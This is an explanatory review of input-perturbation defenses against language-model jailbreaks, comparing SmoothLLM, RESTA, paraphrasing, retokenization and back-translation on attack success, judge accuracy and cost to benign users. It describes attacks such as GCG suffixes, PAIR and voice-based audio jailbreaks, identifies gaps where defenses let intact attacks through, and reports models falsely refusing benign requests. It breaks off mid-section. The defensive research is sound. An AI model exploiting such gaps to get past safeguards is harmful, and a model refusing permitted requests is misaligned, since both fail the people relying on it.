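# Input-perturbation defenses against jailbreaks and what they cost ordinary users

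## How changing an input can stop a jailbreak

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text and, increasingly, to images and recordings. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Input-perturbation defenses aim to counter jailbreaks by adding noise to the input, erasing parts of it or rewriting it before it reaches the model. Many do this several times and combine the results. These defenses leave the model itself unchanged, so an operator can add one to a model that someone else built. Part of the burden falls on users who mean no harm, because the defense alters their inputs too.

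### Jailbreaks and judges

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark for attacks and defenses, state the attacker's problem this way: given a harmful goal G, find a sequence of tokens P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

LLM(P) is the model's response to the prompt P, and the judge is the rule or model that classifies that response as harmful or a refusal. Because models usually generate text partly at random, the same prompt can succeed as a jailbreak on one try and fail on the next. *SoK*, a survey of external safeguards by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), therefore describes the attacker as maximizing the probability that the judge returns True.

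The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. The simplest judges search a response for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none, but a response without these phrases can still be harmless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models. An attack that uses rarely spoken languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored the responses using written instructions. They read 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

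Some judges are much more accurate than string matching. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts, and agreement ranged from 56.0% for string matching to 90.7% for the open model Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The most accurate judge, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. Judges that gave one overall verdict matched the labels less often.

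Changing the input can also make a defense harder to evaluate. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced a much-tested defense that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. When they altered the prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words. Several commonly used judges classify that reply as a successful jailbreak, so the defense can look less effective than it is.

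A judge reads the model's response, whereas a safety filter is a classifier that labels an input harmful or safe without answering it. A filter used alone doesn't change the input. Wang and colleagues call such defenses "static" and call those that alter the input to break an attack "dynamic". Some defenses combine the two by altering the input and then running a filter on the altered copies.

### What carries the attack

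How much a change to the input can do depends on where in the input the attack is. Some attacks depend on a meaningless string, and the standard example is GCG, an automated method that appends a nonsensical-looking suffix to a harmful request. Such strings are easy to detect by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

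Other attacks rely on persuasive wording. The prompt is fluent and reads like something a person might type, such as a role-play, a hypothetical or a professional pretext, and it sometimes spans several turns of conversation. PAIR, the usual automated test of this kind, uses one language model to refine prompts against another. Papers label these attacks inconsistently. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows common usage in calling GCG a token-level attack and PAIR a prompt-level one, while Pratap and colleagues call both token-level.

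An attacker can jailbreak a model through an image or recording by adjusting the pixels or sound wave, often too slightly for a person to notice, while the picture or spoken words stay the same. Audio attacks can also change the voice, which falls between changing the wording and making small signal changes. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that use the voice (accent, emotion, age, speaking rate) from those that use wording or the waveform. Across ten open audio models, trying many voices and languages for one request succeeded 45.8% of the time on average, the highest rate of any attack tested, compared with 7.1% for harmful requests simply read aloud. This comparison somewhat overstates the voice attack's advantage, because the attack counts as a success if any one of the versions tried works.

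### The bet on fragility

Input-perturbation defenses rely on the assumption that small changes will break an attack tuned to exact characters or pixels but preserve the meaning of an ordinary request. A question with a few typos still means the same thing, but a string that an optimizer found by trying thousands of variants has no meaning to preserve and works only because of its exact characters.

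The original evidence comes from Robey and colleagues, who tested GCG suffixes on two small open models from 2023. The suffixes jailbroke Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama 2 51% of the time. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix pushed the success rate below 1% for some kinds of edit, though the paper's text and figure caption differ on which kinds. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a later defense, traces all input-transformation methods to this fragility in the suffixes.

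*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to images. It makes altered variants of an input, collects the model's response to each, and flags the input if the responses diverge by more than a set threshold. It correctly classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs in a dataset covering 15 types of attack, some of which hijack a model for another task and so are not jailbreaks in the sense used here. These results are good evidence that attacks and ordinary inputs differ in stability on average, but the system still misclassified around one in six inputs, some of them harmless.

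Changing the input is much less effective against jailbreaks that rely on persuasive wording. A role-play prompt still works as role-play after a few letters are swapped, and a rewrite that keeps the prompt's meaning also keeps the attack, because the attack lies in the meaning. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 8.6%, but PAIR's only from 98% to 52%.

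Pratap and colleagues found even less benefit. They collected 100 persuasive prompts, mostly from public sources, and ran them on six open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The mean success rate was 13.33% with no defense and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. Four of the six models refused every prompt when undefended, so those means depend mostly on the other two. With the defense, the success rate rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1, though the fall is small enough to be chance. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success roughly in half or more but barely changed the mean for these prompts. One plausible reason is that PAIR adjusts its wording against a particular model until something works, so some of its successes may depend on the exact phrasing, whereas prompts that circulate online haven't been tuned to the model under test.

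### From request to reply

Most of these defenses are variations on one pipeline: perturb the input, optionally repair it, run the model or a safety filter, judge the results, combine them, and reply. A perturbation is a change the defense makes to an input before it reaches the model. Smoothing means running a model on many randomly perturbed copies of one input and combining the results by vote or average.

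Lin and colleagues show a harmless request at several stages of their defense, DR-Smoothing, using Vicuna as the model. The user wants an all-lowercase letter asking a friend to vote.

1. Perturb. The defense makes several copies of the request, ten in the standard setting, and randomly changes a small share of the characters or words in each. In the printed copy the changes hit "all", "ask" and "them". When the model answered this damaged copy directly, it wrote a polite letter with ordinary capitals. The letter was harmless and did not do what the user had asked.
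2. Repair. A second pass rewrites each damaged copy as normal text, for instance by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarizing. The printed copy now asks for a message "using only lowercase letters", and the model's answer to it is in lowercase.
3. Run. The model answers every repaired copy separately.
4. Judge. The judge marks each answer as an acceptance or a refusal.
5. Combine. If more than half of the answers are acceptances, the request passes. With ten copies, a five–five tie means refusal.
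6. Reply. For a request that passes, the model answers the original wording. For one that fails, the defense returns one of the refusals, picked at random.

A letter about voting gives the model little reason to refuse, so the request should pass the vote, and the user then gets an answer to the request as typed. Standard SmoothLLM has no repair stage and instead returns one of the answers to the damaged copies, so its user could well receive the letter with capitals.

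Other designs drop or replace stages. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt, runs a safety filter on the shortened versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them, without a majority vote. *AlcaTRAz* applies a single learned rewrite, so it has nothing to combine. For images and audio, designers often use the term "purification" for processing an input to remove an attacker's changes while keeping its meaning. Feng and colleagues describe audio defenses that do this by adding random noise to drown out the attacker's noise.

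### Measuring protection and harm

Two numbers describe protection. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when a jailbreak is used. The defense success probability is the chance that a randomized defense stops a particular attack prompt on one attempt. The result can vary between attempts because the defense changes the prompt at random each time.

Attackers can try again when an attempt fails. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A defense that stops 99% of attempts may therefore stop a persistent attacker less than half the time, provided the attempts are independent and nobody cuts the attacker off.

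Two more numbers measure what ordinary users lose. A benign prompt is a request from a user with no harmful aim, which the model should answer. The false refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the system refuses. Feng and colleagues call this the benign refusal rate, while Wang and colleagues use the false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. Task accuracy is the share of benign test questions or instructions that the system answers correctly. If the system answers the request for a lowercase letter with one that contains capitals, it has not refused, so the failure lowers task accuracy but does not affect the false refusal rate. On the instruction-following test that includes this request, Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 38.1% to 19.8%.

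Measured refusal rates also depend on the choice of benign prompts. *JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The benign requests are hard cases by design, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some are borderline. Feng and colleagues tested their audio models on this set and found that the models refused 17.1% of the benign requests without any defense. Adding a safety instruction, which is simpler than perturbation, cut average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of benign requests to 46.1%. Reporting only the drop in attack success would be very misleading, although refusal rates would presumably be lower in everyday traffic.

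All of these are measurements of robustness, so they cover only the attacks that somebody ran. Certified robustness rests on a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit, known or unknown, changes a decision. The best-known certificates cover image classifiers and depend on adding continuous random noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that such noise has no direct equivalent for text, which is made of separate tokens.

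### Four aims for a defense

Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM along with four aims for jailbreak defenses, which remain a convenient standard. A defense should stop attacks, both in tests and provably, including attacks by people who know how it works. It should avoid needless refusals and preserve the model's ability to produce normal text. It should be efficient, requiring no retraining and few extra runs of the model. And it should work with any model, including closed ones that outsiders can access only through prompts.

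Smoothing does well on the last aim, since it only needs to send prompts and read responses. It does less well on efficiency, because every copy requires another run. Lin and colleagues timed DR-Smoothing at 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run.

The first two aims conflict. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Robey and colleagues note that, with their own method, changing every character of a prompt would defeat any attack in it but leave the model with nonsense to answer. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the same system has also been tested on benign prompts at the same settings. According to *AlcaTRAz*, most studies of prompt perturbation do not explicitly measure how it affects the answers benign users get.

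## Random changes to a prompt, combined by vote

SmoothLLM is the simplest defense that exploits the fragility of optimized attack strings, and papers on later text defenses often use it as a baseline. Robey and colleagues released it in October 2023, a few months after GCG appeared. One random edit may miss the characters that matter in a GCG suffix, so SmoothLLM randomly edits many copies of the prompt and combines the results by vote.

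### Ten damaged copies

An operator chooses three numbers: N, the number of copies; q, the percentage of characters to change in each copy; and γ, the maximum share of harmful responses allowed in the vote.

1. The defense makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q percent of the characters in each.
2. The model responds to every copy.
3. A judge marks each response as harmful or safe.
4. If the share of harmful responses is greater than γ, the vote comes out harmful. Otherwise it comes out safe.
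5. The defense picks one response at random from the winning side and sends it to the user.

Write Q₁ to Q_N for the edited copies, and let JUDGE equal 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The vote V is then

V = 1 if (1/N) Σ JUDGE(LLM(Q_j)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise.

The default γ is 1/2. With ten copies, a harmful result needs six harmful responses, and a five–five tie counts as safe.

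Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of edit. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen position. A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one. A patch replaces a run of consecutive characters with random ones. At q = 10%, the defense inserts or replaces three characters in the 31-character question "Which birds sleep while flying?" Insertion might turn it into "Whijch birds sle%ep while flyRing?", swapping into "Whi4h birds sleQp while fl!ing?", and patching into "Which biq7L sleep while flying?". The edits can land anywhere in the prompt because the defense doesn't detect whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

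If harmful responses win the vote, SmoothLLM sends the user a harmful response, because it has no refusal of its own. When it stops an attack, the refusal comes from the model, which has received a harmful request with some typos and a broken suffix and rejected it as it was trained to do. SmoothLLM therefore does little for a model that would have answered the request without the suffix.

A user who asks a harmless question gets an answer to a damaged copy of it. In Penn Engineering's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, Robey gives the example of a 200-character prompt with 10 changed characters, which a person can still understand. At this rate, q = 5%, scattered swaps leave a five-letter word unchanged about 77% of the time. The figure drops to 59% at q = 10% and 33% at q = 20%.

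### What the vote adds

Take one attack prompt, and let α be the chance that an edited copy of it gets a safe response. The copies are independent random draws, so the number of safe responses behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The defense success probability at γ = 1/2 is the chance of at least N/2 heads:

DSP = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

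where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The table works this out for a few values.

| Chance that one copy is safe (α) | Vote safe, N = 2 | Vote safe, N = 10 | Vote safe, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more common. If random edits break an attack 80% of the time, a vote over ten copies nearly always stops it. If they break it 40% of the time, ten copies stop it slightly less often than one, and twenty less often still. Ties count as safe, so when each copy has an even chance of breaking the attack, ten copies stop it 62% of the time rather than 50%. The tie rule helps most with two copies, because the attack then has to survive both edits.

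These figures apply to one prompt at a time, and averaging over many prompts can mislead. Suppose edits always break half the attacks in a test set and never break the other half. The average α is 0.5, but the vote stops exactly half the attacks however many copies it uses. Adding copies helps only with attacks that edits usually but not always break.

The value of α depends on q and on how many characters of a suffix have to change before it stops working. Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming a sharp cutoff at k characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

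### Results against GCG and PAIR

The main tests used Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, with two to ten copies and q between 5% and 20%. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Changing 5% of the characters was enough to halve the rates.

With only two copies and q = 10%, swaps cut GCG's success from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Patches were less effective, leaving success rates of 39.8% and 11.0%, probably largely because a patch can miss the suffix entirely. The average attacked Vicuna prompt had 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix. A randomly placed 17-character patch falls entirely within the readable request about 35% of the time, leaving the suffix intact, while 17 scattered swaps almost never all miss the suffix.

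The paper's headline chart plots SmoothLLM's results with the best-performing combination of settings that Robey and colleagues tried, but an operator facing unknown attacks can't choose settings this way. In that chart, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. In a separate comparison with fixed settings (ten copies, q = 5%), it cut PAIR's success on the same model about sixfold. That comparison also included a perplexity filter, which blocks any prompt above a set perplexity. The table gives attack success rates.

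| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

SmoothLLM blocked more PAIR attacks than the perplexity filter did on Vicuna and GPT-4, but PAIR still succeeded 47% and 25% of the time, respectively. Against GCG, the filter did just as well as SmoothLLM. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found that a perplexity filter could catch every GCG prompt in its test while rejecting fewer than 1% of benign prompts. An operator worried only about GCG would therefore have little reason to scramble everyone's prompts. The reason to use SmoothLLM would have to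 be attacks that a perplexity filter misses, but its results against those are much weaker.

Reported results conflict for RandomSearch, an automated attack that combines a handwritten template with an optimized string. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Hase and colleagues cite benchmark success rates of 68% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2 with SmoothLLM in place. In their own test, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on undefended Vicuna. Best-case settings and the choice of target model may each explain part of the disagreement. The template is ordinary prose, so typos would probably have little effect on it.

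In their preprint, Robey and colleagues called SmoothLLM the state of the art against four attacks, including GCG and PAIR. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they claim only "improved robustness" against these attacks.

### When confusion counts as a jailbreak

In the GCG tests with four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than changing a smaller share. This seemed backwards, because heavier edits should do more damage to a suffix and so lower the rate.

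This happened because Robey and colleagues used a keyword rule to judge GCG attacks on open models. The rule counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained one of a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". In one of their examples, the original request was for a website that helps people cheat on exams. After 20% of the characters had changed, Llama 2 thanked the user for the guidelines and explained that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The reply helps nobody cheat, but it was scored as a successful attack because it contains none of the listed phrases.

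Llama 2 answered like that because its usual system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's text, includes an instruction to explain the problem when a question makes no sense (Hase and colleagues reproduce the prompt in full). The effect may have shown up with few copies because two confused replies out of two win the vote, whereas with ten copies it takes six.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) saw the same kind of reply but scored it differently in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, where they tested SmoothLLM as a baseline for their own defense. They took GCG prompts for 50 harmful requests, all of which worked on undefended Vicuna, and ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and swaps. They counted a response as a success only if it recognized the request as harmful and refused it. They read the responses by hand and counted separately those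 in which the model said it had trouble understanding. The last column below shows the remaining responses, which should be roughly the share of harmful answers.

| Characters changed | Recognized and refused | Did not understand | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 15% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 30% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

At 30% noise, SmoothLLM does very badly by Ji and colleagues' measure, which counts confused replies as failures. The failures that remain without those replies are at their lowest. This remainder is the better measure of protection, because a puzzled reply to a garbled bomb request does no harm. But a model that can't make out three-quarters of its attacked prompts will presumably have trouble with short benign ones too, which is why Ji and colleagues count confusion as failure.

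PAIR prompts produced fewer puzzled replies, 24% at the heaviest setting. Subtracting those replies in the same way leaves 38% at 5% noise and 22% at 30%, so a good share of the fluent prompts still worked even at a noise level that would make the system nearly unusable.

### What the edits cost

Robey and colleagues measured the cost to ordinary users on multiple-choice benchmarks. PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two options per question. OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions with four options. These are the accuracies at q = 5% with 20 copies, the largest number they tried:

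| Benchmark | Model | No defense | Patches | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Llama 2 | 76.7% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| PIQA | Vicuna | 77.4% | 71.9% | 66.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 | 33.8% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| OpenBookQA | Vicuna | 33.1% | 25.8% | 23.2% |

The main text of the SmoothLLM paper reports PIQA results for patches, which lowered accuracy by about six points. But the attack success rates below 1% came from swaps, which lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, so on Llama 2 swaps wiped out almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. A fair summary of SmoothLLM has to report protection and accuracy loss for the same kind of edit.

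On OpenBookQA, both models lost nearly all their advantage over guessing at q = 5%. Robey and colleagues describe the defended scores as close to the undefended ones, and the gap is only seven to ten points, but guessing would score 25%. The third benchmark, ToxiGen, has models label statements as toxic or not. It provides little evidence either way, because the undefended models scored only 51.6% and 52.9%, and guessing would score about 50%.

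More copies raised PIQA accuracy. With swaps at q = 5%, Llama 2 scored 55.1% with two copies and 64.3% with twenty. Robey and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the majority vote. However, the algorithm's vote is on whether responses are harmful, which doesn't favor correct answers to a harmless question. The gain suggests that on these benchmarks the vote was over the answers themselves. That is possible for multiple choice, but not for a request to write a letter or code, because ten copies would produce ten different texts. The user then gets the answer to one damaged prompt, however many copies are made.

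Open-ended instructions are closer to what people ask for in practice. On a test of whether responses follow explicit instructions, accuracy with ten copies fell roughly linearly as q rose, for both patches and insertions. Robey and colleagues judged the trade-off manageable up to q = 5%. But a few months later, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which shares several authors with SmoothLLM, called the trade-off between robustness and normal performance "unfavorable" for character-level edits and used edits that preserve meaning instead.

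Waiting time grows much more slowly than the number of copies. Vicuna took 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 seconds with ten, on one type of graphics processor. Robey and colleagues contrast this with GCG, which needs about 256,000 queries and around 90 minutes to produce one suffix on the same hardware. This comparison somewhat overstates the defense's advantage, because an attacker can generate a suffix once and reuse it, while the operator must run the extra copies for every prompt, and nearly all users are not attacking anything.

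### Answering the original after a safe vote

Most of the accuracy loss arises because the user gets an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt. One remedy is to use the copies only for the vote and, if the vote comes out safe, have the model answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried this and raised γ to (N − 1)/N. On the instruction-following test, accuracy matched the undefended model's at every q. Protection also appeared to hold. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 0% of the time against the variant and 1% against standard SmoothLLM, while PAIR succeeded 43% and 47% of the time, respectively.

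It is hard to see how the rule as written could produce those attack results. With γ at (N − 1)/N, the vote comes out harmful only if all ten copies get harmful responses. Otherwise the vote is safe, and the model receives the original prompt intact. If a GCG suffix always works when intact and the edits break it 90% of the time, the chance that all ten copies get harmful responses is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The vote is therefore almost always safe, and the model receives a working jailbreak. This failure becomes more likely as the edits get better at breaking the attack. Moving γ back to 1/2 wouldn't help, because most copies of a fragile attack would still get safe responses.

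*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's thesis, states the rule in the same words, so the experiments may have used code that differs from the description. The rule Lin and colleagues use in DR-Smoothing would fit both sets of results. There, the judge sorts responses into acceptances and refusals, and the original goes through only if acceptances win the vote. A judge that only checks for harm can't distinguish a refusal to explain bomb-making from a soup recipe, because both are harmless.

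Sorting by refusal closes the largest gap, but some exposure remains. Standard SmoothLLM never shows the model the prompt as typed, and any version that does gives the attacker an opening. The attacker needs a prompt that draws a harmful answer when intact but harmless answers when edited. This could happen by accident if the edits garble a request so badly that the model says it doesn't understand. If the judge counts that reply as an acceptance because it contains no refusal, the original prompt goes through.

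### Noise on token embeddings

Changing characters is a clumsy way to add a small amount of noise, because a single wrong letter can change which tokens the model splits a word into, and how many. A small change to the text may therefore be a large one for the model. RESTA, a defense by Hase and colleagues, leaves the text alone and adds random noise to the embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens in all later calculations. It adds noise only to the user's part of the input, since an attacker can't alter the system prompt or the fixed text around the user's message.

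RESTA also differs from SmoothLLM in how it votes. SmoothLLM generates a whole response for every copy of the prompt and then has a judge compare the responses. RESTA makes ten noisy versions of the embedded prompt and builds a single response from all of them, one token at a time. The model predicts the most likely next token for each version, and the most common prediction becomes the next token of the response. RESTA adds that token, without noise, to all ten versions before the next vote. Because RESTA doesn't use a judge, there is no second model to run or protect.

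The vote covers only the first 20 tokens. After that, the model continues alone from the clean embeddings of the original prompt and the opening that the ten versions agreed on. A response that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to comply, and one that opens with "Sorry, but I cannot" usually goes on to refuse. Hase and colleagues rely on this pattern, which GCG also exploits. If the opening determines whether the model complies, running ten versions beyond it wastes computation. The rest of the answer also benefits from the undamaged prompt, much as it does in the SmoothLLM variant that answers the original prompt.

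That design carries a similar risk, because from the 21st token on the model is again responding to the intact attack, and whether it keeps refusing depends on the text already generated. Hase and colleagues capped responses to attack prompts at 150 tokens, so their tests would have missed a response that began with a refusal and complied after that point.

They compared four kinds of noise, with σ setting the strength:

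- Isotropic noise adds an independent random amount to every number in the vector.
- Hard directional noise only lengthens or shortens the vector along its own line. The idea is that a vector's direction may carry much of the token's meaning.
- Soft directional noise scales the random amount for each number by that number's share in the vector's direction.
- Orthogonal noise pushes the vector only at right angles to its original direction.

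The values of σ aren't comparable across these types of noise. Isotropic and orthogonal noise cut GCG's success on Vicuna from nearly its undefended level to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04, while hard directional noise needed values from 0.2 to 1.2. An embedding contains thousands of numbers, so a small disturbance to each adds up to a large one overall.

To measure the effect on ordinary use, Hase and colleagues used two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a language model, here GPT-4o, compares responses to 805 prompts with fixed reference responses. The score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. The table shows results for Vicuna 13B, with SmoothLLM set to ten copies and 10% swaps, and RESTA set to hard directional noise at σ = 1.0. The two attack columns show success rates for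 stored prompts made against undefended Vicuna.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA did better than SmoothLLM in every column. On AlpacaEval, RESTA kept most of the undefended model's score, while SmoothLLM lost more than half of it. On IFEval the two were close, and both reduced the model's accuracy by more than two-fifths. Noise seems to make the model worse at following exact instructions even when general quality stays mostly intact, perhaps because meeting a required word count or format depends on a few tokens that the noise can obscure.

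With less noise (σ = 0.4), RESTA scored 60.5% on AlpacaEval and 44.4% on IFEval, almost as high as with no defense, but PAIR still succeeded half the time. For RandomSearch on Vicuna, Hase and colleagues report results with a different kind of noise, soft directional at σ = 1.5, which cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 44%. As with SmoothLLM's headline chart, choosing the setting to suit the attack makes the defense look better than it is. The fixed setting in the table is a better guide to what an operator could expect.

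To separate the two ideas in RESTA, Hase and colleagues also tested a hybrid that kept the token-by-token vote and the 20-token limit but replaced the embedding noise with character edits. On Vicuna, the hybrid scored 31.4% on IFEval, and GCG attacks succeeded 44% of the time. RESTA at σ = 0.8 had the same IFEval score, but GCG succeeded only 9% of the time, so embedding noise gave far more protection at the same level of instruction-following. The hybrid still scored 47.5% on AlpacaEval, well above SmoothLLM. This suggests that a good part of RESTA's advantage in ordinary quality comes from returning to the clean prompt rather than from the type of noise, although the hybrid also used milder edits (8% patches).

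On Llama 2, the type of noise made little difference. RandomSearch succeeded 69% of the time without a defense and 0% with either RESTA or the hybrid, each at a very low noise level. The hybrid scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (50.5% against 48.9%), and RESTA scored slightly higher on IFEval (36.8% against 34.2%). The attack was so fragile on this model that swapping 2% of the characters was enough to stop it.

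SmoothLLM works with closed models, but RESTA requires access to the model's internals to add noise to embeddings and vote on each token. A company that builds on someone else's closed model would need the provider to run RESTA.

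## Rewriting the prompt before the model answers

In this defense, a language model restates the prompt in normal prose, and the target model answers the restatement. Random edits also break attack strings, but they make the whole prompt less like the text the model was trained on, while rewriting makes it more like that text. A typical request is already close to normal prose, so a good rewrite barely changes its meaning. A GCG suffix has no close equivalent in normal prose, so the rewriter has to drop it or guess what it means, and both remove the exact characters that the attack needs.

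*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* measured how paraphrasing changes the coherence of attacked prompts on Vicuna. GPT-3.5 rated harmful requests 4.4 out of 5 for coherence without a suffix and 2.1 with a GCG suffix. After Vicuna paraphrased the attacked prompts, the rating rose to 3.5.

Paraphrasing often preserves some of the suffix's content. The same researchers read 100 paraphrased GCG prompts and found that the suffix had disappeared entirely from only 17. In the other 83, it had become a readable instruction about tone, format or programming language, such as a request to use mathematical concepts humorously. People who saw two paraphrases and the model's response to one of the original prompts picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GCG suffixes therefore aren't pure noise to the model. But the leftover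 meaning is seldom enough for a jailbreak. A vote over ten paraphrases cut GCG's success rate from 97.3% to 15.3%.

### Paraphrasing and retokenization

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest version, in which GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt once and a small open model answered the paraphrase. The table shows how often the models complied.

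| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, paraphrased | Harmful request without GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing undid nearly all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped Alpaca only slightly, because Alpaca answers almost any harmful request even without an attack. The small improvement came about because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

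Paraphrasing lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a benign prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit on paraphrases probably also hurt performance on longer instructions. Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a user whose prompt was flagged by mistake would still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

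Another defense, retokenization, leaves the text alone and changes how the model splits it into tokens. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging shorter pieces, and randomly skipping some merges might turn "studying" into "study" and "ing". The hope was that this would disrupt the token combinations an attack relies on, while the model would still understand ordinary text because its training data is full of misspellings and odd splits.

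Skipping 40% of merges made GCG less successful on Vicuna and Guanaco but made no difference on Falcon. It also made Guanaco answer more harmful requests that had no suffix, so the rates with and without the attack were about the same. AlpacaEval scores fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues concluded that models trained to refuse normally tokenized requests are worse at refusing when the tokenization is unusual. This is a good reason to prefer rewriting, since these defenses rely on the model's own refusals, which strange input can weaken.

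### Guessing the request from the answer

Back-translation reconstructs the request from the model's response, which an attacker controls less directly than the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, describe these steps:

1. The target model responds to the prompt as typed. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads only the response and guesses what the user asked. If several requests would fit, its instructions tell it to give the most harmful one.
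3. The defense calculates how probable the start of the response would be if the guess were right. If the probability is too low, it discards the guess and returns the original response.
4. If the guess passes, the target model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original response.

A benign user therefore gets either an undamaged answer or a false refusal. Step 3 is meant to catch bad guesses from step 2, which can cause false refusals. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates responses to 80 benign prompts from 1 to 10, Vicuna 13B scored 6.80 with no defense, 6.11 with the defense but without step 3, and 6.34 with step 3 included.

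The next table compares defenses on the same model. AutoDAN is an automated attack that refines handwritten jailbreak templates, so its prompts are readable.

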